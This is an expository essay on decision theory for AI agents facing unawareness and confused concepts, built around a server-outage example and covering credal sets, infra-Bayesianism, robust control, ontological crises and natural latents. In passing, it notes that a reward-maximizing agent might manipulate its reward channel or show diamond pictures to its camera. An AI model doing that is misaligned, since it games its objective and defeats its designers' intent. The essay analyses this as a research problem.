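| Add the clock at 20% now | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| Add it at 20% from the start, then apply both test results again | 33% | 5% | 62% |

Both rows keep the odds of disk to network at about 6.3 to 1, so both obey reverse Bayesianism, but the most likely cause differs between them. The first row is correct if the engineer already took the tests into account, and the second if the 20% is how often clock changes cause outages in general. An agent that stores only its current probabilities can't do the second calculation, which requires the original prior and the test results. The agent also needs a record of how it reached each number to tell a case like the flat from a case like the coin.

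The problem is more serious for an agent that has committed itself in advance. An *updateless* agent chooses a plan using its starting probabilities and follows that plan whatever it later observes. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers early artificial general intelligences that are still unaware of relevant possibilities when they come under pressure to make such commitments before their rivals do. It proposes that such an agent should revise its starting probabilities when its awareness grows, and then use the revised ones to reassess its commitment. To do that, the agent has to decide what probability the new possibility would have had at the start, which reverse Bayesianism does not specify.

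## The view that confusion is uncertainty without exact probabilities

An agent that has just thought of a new possibility needs a probability for it, and no rule for revising beliefs as awareness grows supplies one. The agent in version (b) has this problem from the start, because it has no basis for odds between disk and network. Frank Knight called this condition uncertainty and distinguished it from risk, where people know the odds. Later writers call it Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity. On the view that confusion is a form of ambiguity, the agent in (c) went wrong by committing to exactly 60% and 40%, and less exact beliefs would have allowed for the possibility that it was mistaken.

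### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known case for taking ambiguity seriously. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bettor first chooses between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning $100 if it is black, then between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

Most people choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, each time taking the bet whose chance of winning they know. No single probability function is consistent with both choices. Preferring red to black means treating red as more probable than black. Yellow wins in both bets of the second pair, so preferring "black or yellow" means treating black as more probable than red.

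A credal set can produce both choices. It contains every probability function that fits what the bettor knows:

$$P(\text{red}) = \tfrac{1}{3}, \quad P(\text{black}) = b, \quad P(\text{yellow}) = \tfrac{2}{3} - b, \qquad 0 \le b \le \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The bettor works out each bet's expected value under every function in the set, keeps the lowest, and takes the bet whose lowest value is highest:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{p \in C}\ E_p[u(a)]$$

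Here *a* is an option, *u*(*a*) is its utility and *C* is the credal set. Economists call the rule maxmin expected utility, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out its standard form in 1989.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

The set doesn't have to be this wide. The rule gives the usual choices whenever *b* could be either below or above one third.

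Credal sets are normally convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members. Adding these mixtures to a set never changes the lowest expected value of an option, because an average of two numbers can't be below both. Axioms about rational preference also support convexity. Leonard Savage showed that an agent that rationally ranks every pair of options acts as if it had a single probability function. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) notes that similar axioms for an agent that may leave some pairs unranked lead to a convex set of probability functions.

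The agent in (b) can use the maxmin rule to choose an action. If the disk's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, then on the earlier downtimes (2 or 6 hours for replacing the disk, 5 or 1 for rerouting) the worst cases are 6 hours for replacing and 5 for rerouting, so the agent should reroute. If it learns enough about similar machines to put the disk's probability between 60% and 90%, replacing averages at most 3.6 hours and rerouting at most 4.6, so the agent should replace the disk.

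To update a credal set, the agent applies Bayes' rule to each function in it. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) points out that updating only the extreme points is enough, since they determine the rest. If the probability of a disk fault starts between 30% and 70% and the disk then passes its check, with the same pass rates as before, the range moves to between 9% and 34%. A range from 0% to 100% would not have moved, because its extreme points are certainties, which evidence can't shift. An agent that begins in complete ambiguity therefore learns nothing this way.

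### A blue ball

Suppose a blue ball comes out of Ellsberg's urn. Every function in the bettor's credal set gave blue a probability of zero, so updating any of them would mean dividing by zero. Widening the range of *b* wouldn't have helped, because the probabilities of red, black and yellow would still have added up to one.

The blue ball shows how ambiguity differs from unawareness. The bettor was unsure how many balls were black but had never considered that any might be blue. Dominitz and Manski (2026) note in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that, in general, theories with many probability functions define them all on the same state space, fixed in advance. The agent in (b) has ambiguity without unawareness, while the agent in (c) is unaware but has no ambiguity, since it assigns exact odds to a list that omits the cause. Replacing its 60% with a range from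 40% to 80% would not add the clock to the list. So the plain version of the view, which treats (c) as just a harder case of (b), is wrong.

A defender of this view can add a catch-all hypothesis and leave its probabilities inexact. This answers the objection that nobody knows the catch-all's likelihood. In the 2 a.m. outage, different likelihoods put the catch-all's probability at 15% or 90%. An agent with a credal set can report that whole range instead of choosing one figure. The range accurately describes what the agent knows, but it may be of little use to an engineer deciding whether to order a disk.

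### Knowing one regularity and leaving the rest open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, uses credal sets more ambitiously. A Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that could happen, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, so it can specify one feature of the world and leave the others unspecified. The agent has a prior over these hypotheses, much as a Bayesian does over ordinary ones.

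In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy gives the example of a world made of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0 and the others can be anything. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to zeros in the even places. The odd bits might come from a coin, an opponent or a process that no computer can reproduce. A Bayesian can't leave the odd bits open, because averaging over the set produces a single distribution, which gives every bit an exact probability of being 0.

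Stakes make the difference visible. Say an agent may guess each bit, gaining 1.1 points if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or may pass for nothing. Both agents have already worked out that the even bits are 0. The Bayesian treats the odd bits as fair coin flips, so a guess is worth 0.05 points on average and it always guesses. The infra-Bayesian considers the worst distribution in its set, under which any guess about an odd bit is wrong, and passes. Over 100 bits:

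| What produces the odd bits | Bayesian | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 57.5 on average | 55 |
| An opponent who predicts the guesses | 5 | 55 |

The infra-Bayesian gives up 2.5 points in the first world for a guarantee that also holds in the second.

Such an agent still has to learn which of its hypotheses is true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, state what success would mean. A model *M* gives, for each action *a*, a convex set *M*(*a*) of distributions over what the agent might observe. The model is true if the environment always draws from the permitted set, however it chooses within that set and even if it reacts to the agent's past behaviour. Regret over *T* rounds is the shortfall from the best reward the model could guarantee:

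$$\text{Regret} = \max_{\theta \models M}\left( T \cdot \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} E_\mu[r] \;-\; E_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \right)$$

Here *r* is reward, and θ ranges over the environments consistent with *M*. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

Several models can be true at once. "Anything may happen" is true of every sequence of bits, but it guarantees only a score of zero, which the agent can get by passing. "The even bits are 0" guarantees 55 points per hundred. An agent with low regret against every model on its list does about as well as the highest guarantee among the true ones. If the odd bits all turn out to be 1 and the list includes that model too, the agent will eventually exploit it. The agent is therefore pessimistic only about possibilities that every true model on its list allows.

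This can help with version (c). Suppose one of the server agent's hypotheses is that restoring last night's backup brings the service back within six hours, whatever the cause of the outage. If that also holds after a clock change, the truth lies inside the set, and the agent can rely on the six-hour limit without any concept of a clock change. But the agent still needs a true hypothesis with some useful content. If its only hypotheses are "the even bits are all 0" and "the even bits are all 1", and the even bits alternate, both are false and the guarantee no longer holds. Appel and Kosoy accurately describe realizability as a much weaker assumption in their framework, but the framework still requires it.

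### Updating without contradicting the plan

An agent that applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately can abandon a plan that was best when the agent made it. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym), gives an example in which the agent has no probabilities for which of two worlds, Copy or Reverse Heads, it is in. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In Copy, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

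Judged in advance, the best plan is to say "tails" whichever side lands. This plan is worth at least 0.5, since it is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Naming the side that landed is worth 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. Heads was equally likely in both worlds, so updating them separately changes nothing. Either answer could earn 0, so the agent is now indifferent between following its plan and dropping it. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by recording what the plan was worth on the branch that didn't happen. Saying "tails" after the coin landed tails would have contributed 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

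| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned. In general, each member of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an added constant *b*, and it values a reward function *f* at

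$$\lambda\,E_\mu[f] + b$$

The constant stores the value from branches that observation has ruled out. If the set has only one member, there is no worst case to look for, and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Appel and Kosoy study how fast such agents can learn. In one setting, an agent plays *T* episodes of *H* steps each in a world with *S* states and *A* actions, and an adversary picks each transition from a permitted set. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on regret is proportional to *H*√(*S*³*AT*). An earlier bound grew as *H*²(*SAT*²)<sup>1/3</sup>. A hundredfold increase in episodes multiplies the new bound by 10 and the old one by about 22. The algorithm that achieves the new bound isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient algorithm could match that bound.

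Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler problem without probabilities. Each hypothesis lists the outcomes it permits in a given situation. The laws of physics, for example, limit where a car can be a second from now but don't determine what the driver will do. The learner also predicts a set of outcomes, and makes a mistake if the set omits what happens or includes something the true hypothesis forbids. Kosoy proves that, for any class of hypotheses, the best achievable number of mistakes over *N* rounds stays constant, grows roughly as √*N*, or grows in proportion to *N*. Kosoy assumes that at least one hypothesis fits all the observations, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that is confused in the full sense, with no hypothesis that fits.

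*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, built for small problems in which it repeatedly picks one of two options. In one test, the first option gives a reward with a probability between 30% and 70% and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%, and both probabilities can change at every step. The agent always picks the second, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first kept giving more reward, because an adversary could be luring it into switching. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice, but argue that the ranges alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use.

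In the more informative test, one option gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, but not a safe one, the option that gives rewards more often also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to whether its world is safe, while the Bayesian agents start with a fixed one.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
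|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent beats the Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong, and ties with it when the prior is right. Where nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. That extra regret could still be worth accepting if the catastrophe were bad enough. But every agent in the test had hypotheses covering both kinds of world, so this experiment tests version (b). Nobody tested what the agent does when it has no hypothesis for the kind of trap it faces.

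### When every model may be wrong

A credal set protects an agent that doesn't know which of its models is right. Some economists have asked how to choose even when all of the models may be wrong. Dominitz and Manski describe how Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent approached this problem in monetary policy. Hansen and Sargent took one model of the economy as an approximation, considered every alternative within a fixed distance of it, and looked for the policy with the best worst case across all these models.

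The measure of distance is relative entropy:

$$R(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

This is zero when the alternative *p* matches the model *q*, and it grows as data from *p* would more quickly expose *q* as false. A fixed limit on the distance treats an alternative just inside as fully possible and one just outside as impossible. A penalty avoids that jump. Every alternative counts, but distant ones count for less. For an agent that wants to keep a loss *L* low and has a set of models *Q*, the value of an action *a* is

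$$\max_{p}\Big\{ E_p[L(a)] - \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p \,\|\, q) \Big\}$$

The agent imagines the most harmful distribution it can, but pays a price λ for each unit of distance from the nearest model. It then takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose the server agent has one model, with 70% on the disk and 30% on the network. With downtime in hours as the loss, its totals are:

| Price λ | Replace the disk | Reroute the network |
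|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Near zero | 6 | 5 |

If the penalty for doubting its model is very high, the agent judges its options by ordinary expected loss. If the penalty is near zero, it judges them by the worst case over everything the model allows. At some point as the penalty falls from 5 to 1, the agent's distrust becomes large enough to change its decision.

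λ could also depend on how well the models have done so far. The agent would raise λ if its models kept fitting the data, and come to act like an ordinary maximizer of expected utility, but would lower λ and grow cautious if they kept failing. This is appealing for an agent that may be confused, because its caution then responds to evidence that its list of models is bad. However, the agent would need a sound test of fit, and in version (c) the two passed checks, with a joint probability of 13%, would hardly have changed λ.

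The penalty also leaves some possibilities out. If an alternative gives any probability to something that every model rules out, its relative entropy is infinite, and the agent never considers it, however small the penalty's weight. A model defined over causes, "disk" and "network", therefore still excludes a clock change. A model defined over results can allow for one. If the model is about how many hours of downtime follow each repair, and it gives every length of outage some probability, a clock change is just one more reason the hours might differ from the forecast. The agent can prepare for a long outage after either repair without being able to say what would cause it.

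### Degrees of possibility

Dominitz and Manski, in a paper dated November 2026, change the state space itself. In the standard theory, a state is either possible or not. They give each state *s* a degree of membership, μ(*s*), between 0 and 1, and add a residual state, *r*, for whatever the agent hasn't labelled. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership need not sum to one, so an agent can raise the degree for the disk without lowering it for the network.

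The degrees then act as weights in familiar rules for choice. If the agent maximizes the weighted sum of welfare over a finite list of states, nothing changes, because dividing by the total turns the weights back into probabilities. Weighting the maxmin rule goes wrong. When all welfare levels are positive, multiplying by a membership of zero makes an impossible state look like the worst one. The interesting case is minimax regret, where regret is the amount by which an action falls short of the best action for that state:

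$$\min_{c}\ \max_{s}\ \mu(s)\,\big[\max_{d} w(d,s) - w(c,s)\big]$$

Here *w*(*c*, *s*) is the welfare from action *c* in state *s*. In the server example, rerouting wastes 3 hours if the disk is at fault, and replacing the disk wastes 5 hours if the network is at fault. If both faults have full membership, the agent reroutes, because 3 is less than 5. Lowering the network fault's membership to 0.5 reduces the figure for replacing the disk to 2.5, which is less than 3, so the agent replaces the disk instead.

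The agent can't know the welfare of each action in the residual state, but it may be able to set limits. Suppose that under an unknown cause, replacing the disk could waste up to 8 hours compared with rerouting, and rerouting could waste at most 1 hour. With μ(*r*) at 0.2, the agent still replaces the disk. At 0.4, the agent reroutes because the figure for replacing becomes 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, which is more than rerouting's 3.

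The weighted sum does not rank the two repairs on the same numbers. Replacing leads by half an hour on the known causes, but the residual state could add 0.4 hours to that lead or subtract 3.2. Dominitz and Manski accept that the agent then needs another rule for choosing under ambiguity.

Unlike a credal set over disk and network, this scheme covers the clock change, but it shares the catch-all's difficulties. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to put a number on μ(*r*), and they plan to study whether decision makers find the idea useful. Learning is also a problem, because an agent that updates its weights by Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for the residual state, which nobody knew how to supply. Dominitz and Manski say that under weighted minimax regret, data should not change the degrees at all, because the agent commits to a complete plan before it sees any. A series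 of failed predictions would then not raise μ(*r*), although the agent could have planned in advance to act differently after such a series.

### What precise Bayesians object to

Bayesians who insist on a single probability function have three main complaints about sets, one of which is that they can leave an agent undecided. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) reports no consensus among users of convex sets on how to choose. It names Isaac Levi's rule, which permits any action that is best under at least one function in the set, as the leading candidate. If the disk's probability lies between 30% and 70%, that rule permits both repairs, because replacing is best above 62.5% and rerouting is best below it. The maxmin rule does choose between them, but it considers only the worst case. Defenders can reply that the evidence doesn't favour either repair, and that a precise agent decides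 using a number it made up. But an AI agent on duty during an outage has to act, and a rule that permits both repairs leaves the choice to chance or habit.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* also argues that convexity excludes natural constraints, and it proposes allowing sets that aren't convex. For example, suppose an agent is sure that disk and network faults occur independently, and that either both have a probability of 10% or both have a probability of 90%. An even mixture of these two possibilities gives each fault a probability of 50%, but gives both occurring together 41%, where independence would require 25%. A convex set has to include that mixture, so it can't express the agent's certainty that the faults are independent.

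Another complaint is that the sets are arbitrary. If 60% was too exact, a range from 30% to 70% has two exact ends. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) offers what amounts to a reply. Economists who study partial identification derive bounds from the data and only those assumptions they can defend. Suppose engineers traced 50 of the company's 100 past outages to disks and 30 to networks, and never explained the other 20. Without any guess about those 20, the share due to disks lies between 50% and 70%, and the share due to something not on the list lies between 0 and 20%. These bounds come from the records. Applying them to the next outage requires assuming that it will resemble past ones, but a precise Bayesian usually assumes that too, and also guesses at the causes of the unexplained 20.

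Defenders of sets also argue that agents with exact probabilities can be exploited. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, imagines Omega, an agent that is good at predicting others. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes", and asks one of them. The other player can bet on the answer at the stakes used above, 1.1 for a right answer against 1 for a wrong one, or decline. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, expects to gain 0.05 and bets. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he will get wrong, so he loses 0.475 on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, declines because her credal set includes every way Omega might choose the question.

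The example is a weaker objection to Bayesianism than it looks. Bob loses because he has no hypothesis on which Omega picks questions by predicting him. A Bayesian who gave that hypothesis enough probability would also decline. Ingrid is safe only because her set includes Omega's method. The example does support the claim that a set can cover many such methods at once, whereas Bob would have to think of the right one and give it enough weight.

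The remaining complaint, dilation, is the most technical and perhaps the most troubling. Learning something can widen an agent's set of probabilities, and the agent can know beforehand that it will. Suppose an engineer knows whether the network is at fault, but the agent's probability that it is could be anything from 0 to 1. The engineer tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight. She reports "match" if the coin landed heads and the network is at fault, or if it landed tails and the network is sound. Otherwise she reports "mismatch". Before the report, the agent gives heads a probability of exactly 50%. After "match", the agent knows the coin landed heads if the network is at fault and tails if it is sound, so the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is the same after "mismatch", because the coin then landed heads if the network is sound and tails if it is at fault.

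If someone offers the agent the same stakes on heads, it should accept before hearing the engineer's report, for an average gain of 0.05. After either report, its worst case is a certain loss, so it declines. It would even pay a little not to hear the report, which is strange because the information is free.

Defenders answer that the range is right, because the report has tied the coin to something the agent knows nothing about. That explains the agent's belief but not its behaviour. Infra-Bayesianism addresses the behaviour by having the agent also count what its plan would have gained or lost if the engineer had made the other report. Accepting the bet whichever report comes is worth 0.05 under every distribution in the set, because the coin is fair, while accepting after only one of them could lose 0.5 on average. The agent therefore accepts after "match", although its updated range for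 heads still runs from 0 to 1. An ordinary Bayesian facing this bet can ignore what would have happened after the other report.

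## The view that confusion lies in the concepts

A catch-all, an awareness operator and a credal set each change what an agent does with a list of possibilities, but not the terms the agent uses to write it. They therefore don't help with version (d) of the outage, where every entry is about a single server that a dozen machines have replaced. On the fourth view, this is the central kind of confusion. An agent with bad concepts can have sensible probabilities for every statement it is able to make, even when the things those statements are about don't exist.

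The damage is easiest to see in the agent's goals, because a goal has to refer to something.

### Goals that lose their objects

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. The new model predicts better, but it may contain nothing that the goal refers to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

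One solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. AIXI does this by maximizing the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and reward is only a stand-in that the agent might learn to manipulate.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal. A map φ assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent then values each new state at the expected utility of the old states under that distribution.

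In the worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which it represents as the fourth cell. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new (it need not be a true inverse). The two maps should let each model imitate the other. To imitate a step to the left in the new model, for example, the agent translates its position into the old model, works out the step there and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree on what the agent will see. De Blanc measures every mismatch by relative entropy,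 also known as Kullback-Leibler divergence, and picks the maps that minimize the sum:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

Here *T<sup>x</sup>* is the table of where action *x* leads from each state, *A* is the table of what the agent sees in each state, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. *D* adds up the divergences over all the states. (The formula as printed has an extra map in the second and fourth terms, which fits neither de Blanc's description nor the sizes of the tables.)

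De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs gave the correspondence below. The last column adds a different goal for comparison.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
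| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The middle cell splits almost evenly because it is equally far from both ends. The goal of standing at the right end carries over unchanged, which is what most people would want. A goal of standing in the third of four cells becomes less precise, giving full credit for the new fourth cell and about half credit for the middle one. The half credit comes from the geometry of the corridor, and whoever set the goal might not accept it.

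De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle cell maps back to itself only 28% of the time.

The method has many limits, and de Blanc states most of them. It is ad hoc, it applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. The search found several local optima, so a single run may return a poor map. The agent's sensors and possible actions must stay the same. The method also starts only after the agent has a new model, so it can't detect that the agent's present concepts are failing.

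Suppose the server agent did learn about the dozen machines, but only ever observes whether users can log in. The best map would probably match "the server is up" with whichever states of the pool let users log in. The company might be happy with that, but if the old server also made nightly backups that the agent never saw, the translated goal wouldn't include them, because the map depends only on what the agent can see and do.

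### A diamond maximizer whose physics changes

The two corridors have almost the same structure, but the diamond maximizer, a well-known thought experiment in AI alignment, concerns models that differ much more. Designers want an agent with unlimited computing power to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. They choose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The *ontology identification problem* is how to get a goal to pick out the right things in whatever model of the world the agent comes to hold.

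The problem arises if the agent's hypotheses are Solomonoff's programs, as AIXI's are. A program that predicts well may contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general method for finding the diamonds in it. Rewarding the agent for seeing diamonds doesn't solve the problem, since it could put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

Designers who knew only the physics of 1900 might restrict the agent's hypotheses to universes made of indivisible atoms, with carbon as one type, which would make diamonds easy to count. But real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so none of these hypotheses describes our universe directly. After enough quantum experiments, the agent's best remaining hypothesis might be that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent would then try to make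 diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer, and its behavior in ours would be unpredictable.

Adding quantum universes to the agent's hypothesis space doesn't repair its goal. Suppose the agent gives these universes 99.9% probability, but its utility function counts only indivisible carbon and so assigns them all the same value. They then add the same amount to the expected utility of every action, so the agent chooses as if they had no probability at all. An agent can have the right beliefs and still act on the wrong ones because its goal is defined in the old concepts.

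The natural repair is to redefine carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons. Carbon-14 has six protons and bonds like ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons, so an agent that adopts this definition is deciding that a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Nobody could ask whether it counts in the old terms, and learning more about neutrons won't answer the question. People face a similar choice about chimpanzees. Someone who used to think of persons as indivisible, and now thinks of minds as made of parts, has to decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of the parts.

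An agent could run into the same trouble long before a change in physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its own memory.

### Noticing that a concept has split

Stuart Armstrong, in the talk *"Generalised" models*, calls shifts of this kind *model splintering* and finds them in morality as well as physics. Physicists went from natural motions to forces, then to curved space-time, then to operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Armstrong's example from morality is a Croatian communist of the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. When Yugoslavia broke up a few years later, someone with those loyalties had to work out which to keep.

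An agent can look for splintering by asking whether its goal still has only one reasonable reading. Suppose a sorting robot learns to count "rubes" in a factory where every object is either a red cube or a blue egg. Counting red things and counting cubes give the same answer until a red egg arrives, at which point the concept has splintered. Similarly, "the server is up" splinters when one machine becomes a dozen, because "all the machines are running", "at least one machine is running" and "users can log in" are no longer always true together. An agent that notices this could become more cautious or ask which concept its owner meant.

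The agent should make this comparison with the cases it originally learned from. Suppose the robot moves to a dim warehouse where it can see colour but not shape, and settles on counting red things. If it can later see shapes again but checks only its latest goal, "red" will look unambiguous, even though the original factory data fit "cube" just as well.

This test has a gap, because the robot could also read its goal as "count red things, except the one that arrives next Tuesday", which fits the old cases. Unless the agent can rule out contrived readings, every goal will always have competing ones. What counts as contrived depends on the agent's starting vocabulary, which is itself in doubt. The agent also needs the richer model before it can compare readings. In version (d), if every line of the log contains the word "server", the agent has no second reading to consider.

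Splintering is also narrower than encountering unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs will probably get a white cat wrong, even though its set of concepts hasn't changed.

### Concepts that survive translation

Armstrong's approach deals with a shift after it has happened. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts an agent could adopt now and be sure of translating later. Their question responds to a worry from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pointed out that two models can make identical predictions and have nothing in common internally. In practice, concepts seem to converge a good deal, but Wentworth and Lorell want a guarantee. The evidence for convergence is that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they had already picked out the likely meanings, and that different neural networks often develop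 similar internal representations.

They consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, whose models contain latent variables. A latent variable, or latent, is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as a fault or a temperature. The result needs three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob divide some of their observations into the same two parts, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and give the same probabilities to everything they might see there.
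- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent explains the whole connection between the two parts. Once Bob knows the value of his latent, *X*<sub>1</sub> tells him nothing further about *X*<sub>2</sub>, and the same goes for Alice and hers.
- **Redundancy.** Alice could work out the value of her latent from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone, and also from *X*<sub>2</sub> alone.

In symbols, with Λ for Alice's latent, mediation and redundancy are

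$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that meets both conditions is *natural*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed box. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, and once someone knows the temperature, the detailed state of one portion gives no further information about the other.

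Wentworth and Lorell prove that if agreement and mediation hold, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. In the exact case, the proof starts from the fact that *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, yet *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) always equals *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>). Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent goes with a single value of Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> as his latent, because *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are trivially independent given *X*<sub>1</sub>. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. Bob could also use *X*<sub>2</sub>, so her latent must be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub> as well, and these two requirements together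 are redundancy.

This gives a way to describe what happened to "the server". Suppose the company has offices in London and Tokyo. When there was one machine, logins from the two offices worked or failed together. Either office could tell whether the server was up, and the server's state explained why their logins always matched, so "the server is up" was a natural latent. Now logins from both offices go through a shared router, then to a separate group of machines for each office. Suppose the router and each group of machines are each down 5% of the time, independently. The router's state still explains all of the correlation between the offices' logins. But when London's logins fail, the chance that the router is down is only about 51%, so London can't tell from its own logins whether the router is down. The router's state therefore satisfies mediation but not redundancy, and an engineer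 who uses it can't be sure that a colleague's model contains anything equivalent.

The theorem tolerates small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does it again. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, the two batches have the same majority. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

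The condition that agents agree on observables tolerates less error. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, shows that two agents' natural latents can differ greatly even when their predictions are close in relative entropy. In its example, a channel takes in a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that it outputs the same bits, and Bob is almost sure that it outputs unrelated noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2<sup>50</sup>, so their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because his model has no connection between input and output to explain. A commenter replied that this sensitivity may be correct, since one short paper can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain and change the concepts its readers use.

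Agreement is also the condition that version (d) is most likely to break. The agent's one-machine model predicts that all logins fail together, and the engineers' model doesn't. The theorem can still apply to the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it this way to check which of their concepts a future theory is likely to keep. It is much less useful to an agent whose old predictions were wrong where it needs a translation.

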